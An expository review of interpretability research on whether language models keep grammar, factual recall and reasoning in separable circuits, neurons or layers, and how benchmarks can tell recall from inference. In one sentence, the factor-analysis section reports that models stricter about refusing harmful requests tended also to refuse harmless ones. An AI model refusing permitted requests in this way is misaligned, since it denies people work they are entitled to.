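faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully corrupted score) / (full model's score − fully corrupted score)

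Suppose the full model scores 0.9, the fully corrupted model scores −0.8 and the circuit scores 0.65. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.45 / 1.7, or about 0.853, just above the 85% that Hanna and colleagues required.

### Two measures of similarity

If a model had a single grammar network, the circuits for different formal tasks should mostly overlap. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap with intersection over union, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20 / 180, or 0.11. A difference in size limits the overlap, so a circuit of 100 connections that lies entirely inside one of 400 still has an overlap of only 0.25.

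The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the share of the model's performance on one task that remains when only the circuit for another task is used.

| Median across pairs of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

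The median overlap across all pairs was also 0.11, well above chance, since two random circuits that each held 1% of the connections would overlap by only about 0.005. But two formal circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.15 share only about a quarter of their connections, hardly more than a formal and a functional circuit do, so no single grammar network appears.

Where circuits did overlap, their tasks had something more specific in common. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital overlapped by 0.43, and those for the three tasks that involve tracking a situation overlapped by 0.27 on average. The category task, the one most open to Leivada and colleagues' objection about meaning, grouped with the situation-tracking tasks rather than with the grammar tasks.

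Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for the functional tasks did not fully contain the grammar circuits, even though those tasks also came in sentences. The circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for copying random tokens, neither of which involves grammar, still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. The circuits had mostly MLP layers in common, and every MLP layer in the model belonged to every circuit. Leaving out the shared connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

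Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to the division. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own kind, and the formal tasks, including the category task, grouped together. The grouping became clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, far too little to replace that task's own circuit.

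Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each one contributes. Suppose two circuits of 100 connections share only ten. Their overlap is 10 / 190, or 0.05, but if those ten contribute most of the performance on both tasks, either circuit may do well on the other's task. If they instead share 50 connections that contribute very little, their overlap is 0.33 and neither can do the other's task. Cross-task faithfulness is also biased, because a circuit can score well by leaving out connections that work against the right answer.

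Hanna and colleagues would have preferred to weight the overlap by each connection's effect, but edge attribution is better at ranking connections by effect than at estimating the size of each effect. They therefore consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity. They also acknowledge that a threshold other than 85% could change the results.

### The dispute over "language network" units

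AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, reached a stronger conclusion with the method neuroscientists use to find a person's language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded every number in the hidden state after each layer. They called each number a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They defined the model's "language network" as the 1% of units whose activity was most reliably greater for sentences than for non-words.

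Setting those language units to zero badly impaired the models' language. After "The quick brown fox", intact models continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and so did most models that had lost a random 1% of their units. Mistral-7B without its language units produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, removing 0.125% of the units, chosen in the same way, greatly lowered scores on language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Similar searches gave the expected results in only three models for reasoning units and four for social units.

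Hanna and colleagues reply that the damage may have little to do with language. Some units in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding those values can ruin the model's output. A method that selects units by large differences in activity could easily pick these, and setting them to zero would damage any ability. A random 1% of units would contain few of them, so it is a poor control.

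The objection is plausible but unproven. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference in a unit's activity between sentences and non-words by how much that activity varies. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves this statistic unchanged, so large values alone would not get a unit selected. But a few units with very large values that happened to distinguish sentences from non-words could be enough to cause the collapse. A better control would remove units whose values are typically as large but that do not distinguish the two.

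Even without that control, the experiment does not separate language from thought. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at every task posed in words. A person with global aphasia can still do a sum on paper, but a language model receives every problem as text.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, applied the method to a finer contrast, between grammatical sentences and nearly identical ungrammatical ones. For each of 67 points of English grammar, in seven models, the method selected mostly the same units from two separate halves of the sentences, with an overlap of 63 to 95%. When they randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1%, about what chance would give.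 The method therefore wasn't just picking out unusually large units for this contrast, since it would then have kept selecting the same ones. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on grammar by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not find one network for all grammar either. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar. Agreement formed the clearest group. Subject–verb, determiner–noun ("this boy", "those boys") and pronoun agreement shared 15 to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8% with other kinds of grammar. Languages with similar structure also shared more agreement units.

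### Larger models

Han and colleagues' study is the largest test so far, with 46 tasks and models several times the size of Hanna's. They estimated the importance of each neuron in the MLP layers, much as Hanna and colleagues did for connections, and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons (again as intersection over union), and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. For language, the corresponding figures were 9.9% and 1.0%, which is a larger ratio.

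They then disrupted the neurons they had found with one task while the model did another, by giving them the values they would have had on the version of the problem with a different answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons disrupted | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
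| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disrupting the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points, which makes this a double dissociation between language and reasoning. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, because Han and colleagues never tested a set of neurons on the task they had used to select it. Only the result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

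Some of the apparent conflict with Hanna's results comes from how many neurons or connections each study kept. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to Hanna's ratio of 0.15 to 0.11. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns, and agreement is where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the most sharing. A more varied set of grammar tasks might have overlapped less, but the choice of tasks would not explain why disrupting language neurons spared reasoning.

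The method may miss much of what reading involves. It scores each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions of a problem by its effect on the answer. A neuron that is equally active for "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" therefore scores zero, however much the answer depends on it. Han and colleagues also measured activity only at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed most of the question. The neurons they call language neurons are therefore mainly ones that help to choose the right form of the next word. Their results are good evidence that this choice is separable from reasoning, but weaker evidence that interpreting the question is separable too.

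One example suggests that a model can still interpret a question after losing neurons it uses for language. Han and colleagues set 5% of the neurons in a 32-billion-weight model to zero and asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they removed its top language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Removing its top physical-reasoning neurons instead led it to write well-formed sentences with the wrong physics.

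For an engineer who wants to remove an ability, disrupting more neurons weakens it further but also does more damage to other abilities. In the same model, disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for a task lowered scores on other tasks in its domain by 18.3 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0. Disrupting 5% increased these losses to 43.0 and 16.6 points. The method also exaggerates the effect of removing neurons, because it feeds the model misleading values. When Han and colleagues set the top 0.1% to zero instead, scores in the neurons' own domain fell by 8.5 points for language and 6.2 for formal reasoning, so most of each ability remained.

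None of the six models had been trained to write out long reasoning, as newer models are, and the tasks called for an immediate answer. A model that writes out its reasoning has to produce grammatical text at every step, so damage to its grammar might also affect its conclusions, and these tests could not detect that.

Mahowald and colleagues also proposed that separation makes a model better, but this remains unclear. Han and colleagues think it might, because learning one skill can disturb another when both use the same neurons. They point out that GPT-2, which failed the reasoning tasks, showed a clear division only between language and everything else. But their method looks for neurons that distinguish two versions of a problem, and GPT-2 mostly failed to distinguish them on those tasks. The method would therefore have found little structure there whether separation causes skill or results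 from it. A better test would be to track one model through training and see whether its neurons separate before its scores rise.

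## Can factual recall be cut out of the weights while reasoning survives?

Han and colleagues disrupted a model's choice of word forms and left its reasoning almost unchanged. Facts are harder to separate from reasoning, because most reasoning about the world starts from them. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, made the most direct attempt to separate the two. They deleted the parts of a model's weights that seemed to be used for memorised text, then measured the effect on its knowledge, arithmetic and logic.

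They edited MLP layers, which many researchers regard as a model's store of facts. In simplified form, an MLP layer compares the hidden state with a long list of patterns, called keys. Each key that matches adds its own list of numbers, called a value:

MLP output = Σ (strength of match with key i) × value i

One key might respond to "Kenya" together with "capital", and its value might push the hidden state towards "Nairobi". Wang and colleagues, who compare recall and reasoning, trace this account to Geva and colleagues in 2021. They also cite Meng and colleagues, who changed single facts by editing MLP weights in middle layers. One key often responds to several unrelated features, so Merullo and colleagues needed a better way to divide up the weights.

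### Sharp alone, flat on average

Training leaves the weights near a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss much. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from that point in a particular direction:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

If a model has memorised a passage word for word, its loss on that passage curves sharply in some directions in weight space, so a slight change to the weights involved breaks the recitation and the loss jumps. Earlier researchers used this curvature to detect memorised examples one at a time.

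Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on one memorised passage and zero on 999 other texts, so its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that the model uses on every text, with a curvature of 1 each time, averages 1. The first direction is 100 times sharper on the memorised passage but ten times flatter on average. Other memorised passages don't raise its average, because each has its own sharp directions.

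Low average curvature along a direction in the weights suggests that few texts depend on it. Such a direction may store memorised passages, but it could also support a general skill that the model seldom needs. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the low-curvature directions as memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns".

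### How the cut works

A full record of curvature would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a model with billions of them. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates it with two small tables for each weight matrix:

A = average of a aᵀ  G = average of g gᵀ  curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the list of numbers entering the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. A records which inputs tend to be large together, and G does the same for the gradients. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one table by the whole of the other. The edit then takes four steps:

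1. Run the model on ordinary text, about 20 million tokens in this case, and compute A and G.
2. Find the eigenvectors of each table, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue, which is large if the inputs or gradients are strong in that direction.
3. Pair every input direction with every output direction. Each pair is one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
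4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, set the rest to zero and rebuild the matrix.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. An edit that keeps 60% of the total needs only the first component, so it deletes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers and seven billion weights. Computing the curvature doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used one to choose the layers and the 60% threshold, then tested the result on passages they had held back.

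### What survived

For the main test, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to an extra 0.18 in the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally uncertain.

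| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example, % correct before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Factual questions without it | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0, 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | School word problems (GSM8K): 67.5, 44.7 |
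| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9, 3.4 |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most useful comparison, because both use the same kind of trivia question. The model kept 95% of its score when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article and 83% when it had to rely on its weights. It could still understand a question and find the answer in a text, but it had lost some of the facts stored in its weights.

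The edit nearly eliminated recitation but left at least about three-quarters of factual recall in place. The losses were uneven. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. This is expected because a fact that appears in few texts contributes little to average curvature. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

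Some of the evidence that reasoning survives is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The model's score for judging whether arguments were valid fell from 54% to 52%, which counts as keeping 96% of its score, but guessing would get about 50%, so the model had almost no ability to lose. The paper's example of improved logic is also unconvincing. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False, but it grouped the terms wrongly and miscalculated one of the groups. Better evidence comes from puzzles about who is lying, where the model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after it.

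The curvature calculation may also matter less than it seems to. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that ranked each matrix's components by size, without using any text. It cut recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5, about the same as the curvature edit. In a model with one billion weights, the simpler edit was clearly worse on quotations, leaving 39.6% intact compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit.

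### Why arithmetic fell with recall

In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and set up the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave 260 and the edited one gave 220.

Other tests gave similar results. Scores on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. On a hard multiple-choice exam, mathematics scores fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science scores stayed at about 26%. Long problems exaggerate the damage because one mistake makes the final answer wrong. If each of five calculations had a 92% chance of surviving the edit, all five would survive only 66% of the time. But accuracy on simple two-digit addition and subtraction also fell by at least a quarter of its original level, so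 accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the drop.

General damage to the model doesn't explain these losses either. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains a mask to erase listed passages. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but scores fell only to 76.6% on TriviaQA and 27.2% on multi-step arithmetic. The flat components therefore seem to matter for facts and arithmetic in particular. The result for object counting is less clear, since scores fell steeply under both methods, from 62.4% to 39.6% and 45.6%.

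One explanation is that a model does arithmetic partly by looking up stored results, as people do with multiplication tables. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To get 95 from 36 + 59, the model combined the rough rule that Kumar and colleagues mention with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a total ending in 5. Only two of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need that stored result, so its average curvature could be low even if the training text were full of sums.

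The entry was still more general than a memorised sum. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number, 36, and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model uses the lookup table for citations as well as sums, so the table is part of how it reasons, even though it memorised each entry.

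It is unknown whether OLMo-2 adds in the same way. Merullo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the deleted components contained a precise method of calculation instead of stored results. Either way, an engineer who used this edit to remove memorised text would have to restore arithmetic another way, such as with further training or a calculator.

The experiment also does not show a double dissociation. It harmed recall more than logic, but it included no opposite cut that harmed logic and spared recall.

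### Lower layers for facts, higher layers for reasoning?

Recall would be much easier to cut out if it took place in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Wang and colleagues review evidence linking lower and middle MLP layers to facts, and upper layers to some arithmetic and multi-step problems. They say this evidence does not imply a strict separation, and they make no causal claims from their own measurements. The Goodfire result fits this arrangement poorly, because an edit about three-quarters of the way up the model damaged recall and mostly spared logic.

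Some of the evidence is only correlational. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) compared the internal states of two models, with seven and eight billion weights, when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first. The lower layers stayed similar and the higher layers diverged, which Yang, Gao and Wu take to mean that reasoning happens in the higher layers. But one prompt called for a single letter and the other for a long solution, so the higher layers may have differed because they were preparing different text. The experiment removed nothing from the models, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Correlations can also point to the wrong component. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a correlational ranking and a causal intervention identified the same neuron as responsible in only one of five models.

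Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, did disable components, and reported a double dissociation:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

The random control is a strength, but the effects are small, and the test had only 30 questions for each ability, so a 15-point drop would be four or five questions. The abstract refers to three families of models, but the experiments described used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper places recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, yet the recall layers it lists range from 3 to 25, and the only reasoning layers it lists are 1, 2 and 18. The result is modest evidence that some components matter more to one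 ability, and very little evidence about where they are.

Removing whole layers produces much larger effects. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, removing early layers lowered accuracy on a commonsense test by up to 30 points, while removing later ones hardly changed it. In Qwen, removing certain layers, some of them deep in the network, lowered accuracy on school mathematics by more than 50 points.

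The scoring partly explains that contrast. For commonsense questions, Song and colleagues checked which listed answer had the highest probability, but for mathematics the model had to write out a solution. When they scored a single general-knowledge exam both ways, only the earliest layers mattered under the first method, while middle and deep layers also mattered under the second. A test that requires a long written answer gives a damaged layer many chances to cause an error, whether or not that layer does any reasoning. Mathematics also wasn't confined to the deep layers, since in Llama-3.1-8B it depended heavily on shallow and middle ones.

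*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) compares mathematics with factual recall more directly, again in models with seven and eight billion weights. Removing a critical layer cut mathematics scores by 60 to 80%, while removing any single layer cut scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by at most 10 to 30%. The paper infers that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. The smaller effect on recall could mean that facts are spread across layers, or that the model has more than one way to reach them.

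Good evidence supports both. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts in each of the two models that Song and colleagues used. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the hidden state at the name after a given layer and passed it unchanged to every later layer. On average, the model could still give the correct answer (here, "German") if they froze the state after layer 5 of 32 in Llama or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. So far, this supports the idea that recall happens early.

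Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers that each fact needed, replacing the values in the other layers with those from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Recalling a fact typically took about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, often with gaps between them. About 80% of facts also had an alternative route, which on average finished much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. They call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". But their method forces the model to use the alternative routes, so they could not tell whether it normally does.

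Their measurements cover only the name's position in the prompt. Later layers still have to carry the answer to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. This may explain how the edit to OLMo-2's later layers damaged recall without changing the layers where recall begins.

Attention weights also contribute to memory. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing about 61% of the attention heads in GPT-2-XL cut the number of memorised sequences it reproduced in one test from 5,590 to 315. Perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.2, but this was measured on the same benchmark used to choose the heads. *AI Engram* (2026) edited Llama-3.2-1B to forget a set of invented facts. The edit worked just as well when limited to certain attention matrices and one of the MLP matrices, and failed when those matrices were excluded. Deleting only MLP weights could therefore leave much of a model's memory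 in place.

### When reasoning consists of recall

Some kinds of reasoning could not be separated from facts even if we knew exactly where every fact was stored. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't name Texas, so the model needs the fact that Dallas is in Texas to identify the state, and then the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

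To trace the steps, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then mapped which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together led to "Austin". Another path led to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

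The researchers tested the map by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, and the second lookup worked on whichever state it received.

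Both steps in this chain are recall. The reasoning consists of passing the result of the first lookup to the second, so without the facts there would be nothing to pass. But in the Kenya question, a model that had forgotten both latitudes could still compare them if someone supplied the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas circuit therefore shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often it does.

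Models may not work through longer chains of facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for intermediate and final answers in the hidden states of GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B while the models answered questions requiring two to four facts. With two facts, Llama's intermediate answer became readable at about layer 5 and the final one at about layer 10, as expected if the model works step by step. With four facts, the final answer was readable at about layer 4, before the first intermediate answer at about layer 6. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the order stayed the same after filtering. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later.

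It also cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that models can still answer some multi-step questions after losing the first fact in the chain. If the fact that Dallas is in Texas were removed from Claude, the shortcut might still produce "Austin". Removing a fact can therefore break some of the conclusions that depend on it and leave others intact.

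## Can a test show whether an answer was recalled or worked out?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one that skipped it, and both give the same answer. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, records only whether each answer is right. A model that scores 80% on multi-step questions may have worked out all of its correct answers, recalled all of them, or done some of each.

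The balance can also shift as newer models train on more text. MuSiQue, a test from 2021, was designed so that no model could answer its questions without the accompanying documents. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% on it with no documents.

### Scores from many tests at once

If recall and reasoning varied independently, some models would do well on tests that need facts and badly on tests that need inference, and other models would do the reverse. Factor analysis looks for such patterns across many models. It describes a model's score on each test as

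score = Σ (loading × factor) + remainder specific to that test

A factor is a hidden quantity that each model has more or less of, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on that factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares the tests to exam questions and the models to the people taking the exam. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities: each test has its own, unrelated factor, or all the tests share a single one.

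On general tests, a single factor explains most of the variance in models' scores. Besides the 75% share found across 156 models, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes 90% of the variance in five tests of knowledge, mathematics and code to one factor, though with only 19 models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and two more are larger than random data of the same size would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor and a second one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. In their results, knowledge was therefore partly separate from the general factor, but not from language.

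The number of factors depends heavily on the tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026) covers 134 models and eight safety tests. One factor explains only 47% of the variance, and three explain 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at accepting harmless ones, and strictness about refusing had almost no relation to a factor that included truthfulness. A developer can make a model stricter without making it more capable. A single factor may just reflect model size. No analysis of this kind can classify an individual answer as recalled or worked out.

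### Worlds with invented names

Gu and colleagues tried to make stored facts useless while leaving the reasoning unchanged. They took connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations in them. Toronto became Metrovale and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, which kept the connection between the two names. On one page, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg became Yardley Raleth Quor and every date moved forward by 39 years. A language model wrote pages about the invented world, then put the real names and dates back into the same sentences. This produced two matching sets of 6,290 pages.

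Each question also has a twin. One asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, and the other asks the same about Derek Veylan, who exists only in the invented world. The steps are identical, so Gu and colleagues measure the contribution of stored facts as

knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world

If a model were tested only on the invented world, a failure could mean either that it lacked familiar facts or that the chain of steps was too hard.

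Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones, which confirms that the renaming worked. When the models received ten pages, including all the pages they needed, the gap disappeared, so they could evidently combine facts about names they had never seen. Some did better on the invented version, and the researchers suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the pages it is given.

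The gap returned when the models had to search for the pages. Compared with having no documents, a single search widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. Much of the remaining gap came from the search tool, which found fewer of the right pages in the invented world. The tool uses GPT-5-mini to index the pages, so the gap partly measures how well the tool handles unfamiliar names.

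In a second task, a model had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When the models could see only the links, the advantage of real names was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi-K2 models, and about 20 for the others. Letting the models read the pages reduced this advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini. The models' written reasoning suggests why real names helped. One model on its way to the Brussels page noted that Ghent is in Belgium, a fact not mentioned on any page it had visited. When they could see only the links, GPT-5-mini brought in outside names of this kind at 48% of steps and Gemini at 60%.

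A model that succeeds in the invented world can answer without facts about particular names, but it may still answer the real question from memory. The test also deliberately leaves general knowledge intact, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. If someone renamed Nairobi and Lima and supplied their latitudes, a model would still need to know from training that a smaller southern latitude is further north, and the test would count that knowledge as reasoning.

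### Fast answers and slow answers

Yang and colleagues, who compared layers during immediate and reasoned answers, also used those two conditions to divide up test scores. They ran 15 models on multiple-choice questions twice. In the fast condition, the model had to output a single letter and nothing else. In the slow condition, it reasoned at length first. They count fast accuracy as knowledge and the change as reasoning:

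reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled

On MMLU, a general test with 57 subjects, Qwen 3B scored 60.9% fast and 63.0% slow. The small gain of 2.1 points hides a lot of movement, because reasoning corrected 14.1% of the answers and spoiled 12.0%. The gains also varied by subject:

| Gain from reasoning, percentage points | Average of 15 models | Qwen 1.5B | QwQ 32B |
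| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Physics | 11.5 | 7.2 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry | 8.6 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | −6.9 | 10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −9.0 | 4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −12.4 | −1.5 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning, which cannot supply a missing fact and may introduce errors. That explanation fits the smaller models. But QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason, gained 10.5 points in law and 19.7 in philosophy, so a subject's place in the ranking depends partly on how well the model reasons.

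A fast answer can contain inference, because a model can carry out several steps before it produces its first token, as Claude did with Dallas and Texas. In the paper's example of a fast answer, the model was asked how many ways a department can assign 20 courses to ten professors, two each. It answered "A", the correct option (20!/2¹⁰). It may have remembered a similar problem, eliminated the other options, worked out the answer internally or guessed, but the method classifies the answer as knowledge in every case.

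This matters for the paper's conclusion that larger models improve more in knowledge than in reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen 7B gained 27.6 points from writing out its reasoning, while Qwen 32B gained only 13.9. The larger model may know more mathematics, or it may do more of the reasoning without writing it down, and the fast condition can't distinguish between these explanations.

Guessing causes another problem. On four-option questions, a model that guessed at random both times would change 18.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 18.75% from right to wrong. The smallest Llama model came close to this, at 17.9% and 17.3%. Its fast accuracy was 35.1%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it wasn't only guessing. But much of what Yang and colleagues call "overthinking" in very small models could just be a second guess.

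The slow condition doesn't isolate reasoning either, since writing can help a model recall facts. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual accuracy, finds that reasoning can help a model recall facts it has but cannot replace facts it lacks. Qwen 3-14B answered 12.0% of the questions correctly with reasoning switched on and 9.0% with it off. One Korean model with 32 billion weights did slightly worse with reasoning on.

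### Grading the written steps

If a model writes out its reasoning, a grader can examine each step. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained models to begin each step with a marker for either memory or reasoning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% on three sets of questions, compared with 73.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

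Jin and colleagues shuffled the labels during training to test whether correct labels mattered. Llama-3.1-8B then averaged 79.8%, so correct labels accounted for less than a third of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning. They accounted for all of the gain in the older Llama-2-7B, where accuracy fell from 73.4% with correct labels to 66.8% with shuffled ones, just below the 67.3% from ordinary fine-tuning.

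The trained model did not always use the labels correctly. When GPT-4o-mini checked them, it agreed with 89 to 94% of the memory labels but only 71 to 78% of the reasoning labels. GPT-4o then attributed 78 to 98% of the model's wrong answers to faulty reasoning, depending on the test. One wrong answer was to a question about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The expected answer was a bank, and Jin and colleagues say the model had the right knowledge but missed the point of the question. Yet a model that had never learned that banks use revolving doors for security could make the same mistake.

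*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) grades ordinary written solutions, without special markers. GPT-4o divides a solution into steps and checks any medical claims against textbooks. The share of steps that pass is the knowledge score. For the reasoning score, a separate model measures the perplexity of the correct answer after each step. A useful step should make that answer less surprising. The score is the average drop per step, and because each step starts where the previous one ended, the intermediate values cancel:

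reasoning score = (perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last) / number of steps

If perplexity falls from 4 to 2, the score is 0.5 for a four-step solution and 0.25 for an eight-step one, regardless of which steps caused the drop.

This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that fine-tuning on worked examples damages reasoning. In mathematics, the reasoning score fell from 0.13 to 0.09 after fine-tuning, but accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.9%. The paper notes that fine-tuned models add redundant steps, which would lower the score even if the inference were just as good. The knowledge score has a different limitation, which is that it depends on which facts a model writes down as well as which ones it has. In medicine, it rose from 49.7 to 60.2 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The paper attributes this rise to the model learning to avoid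 lines of reasoning with false claims, not to it learning new facts.

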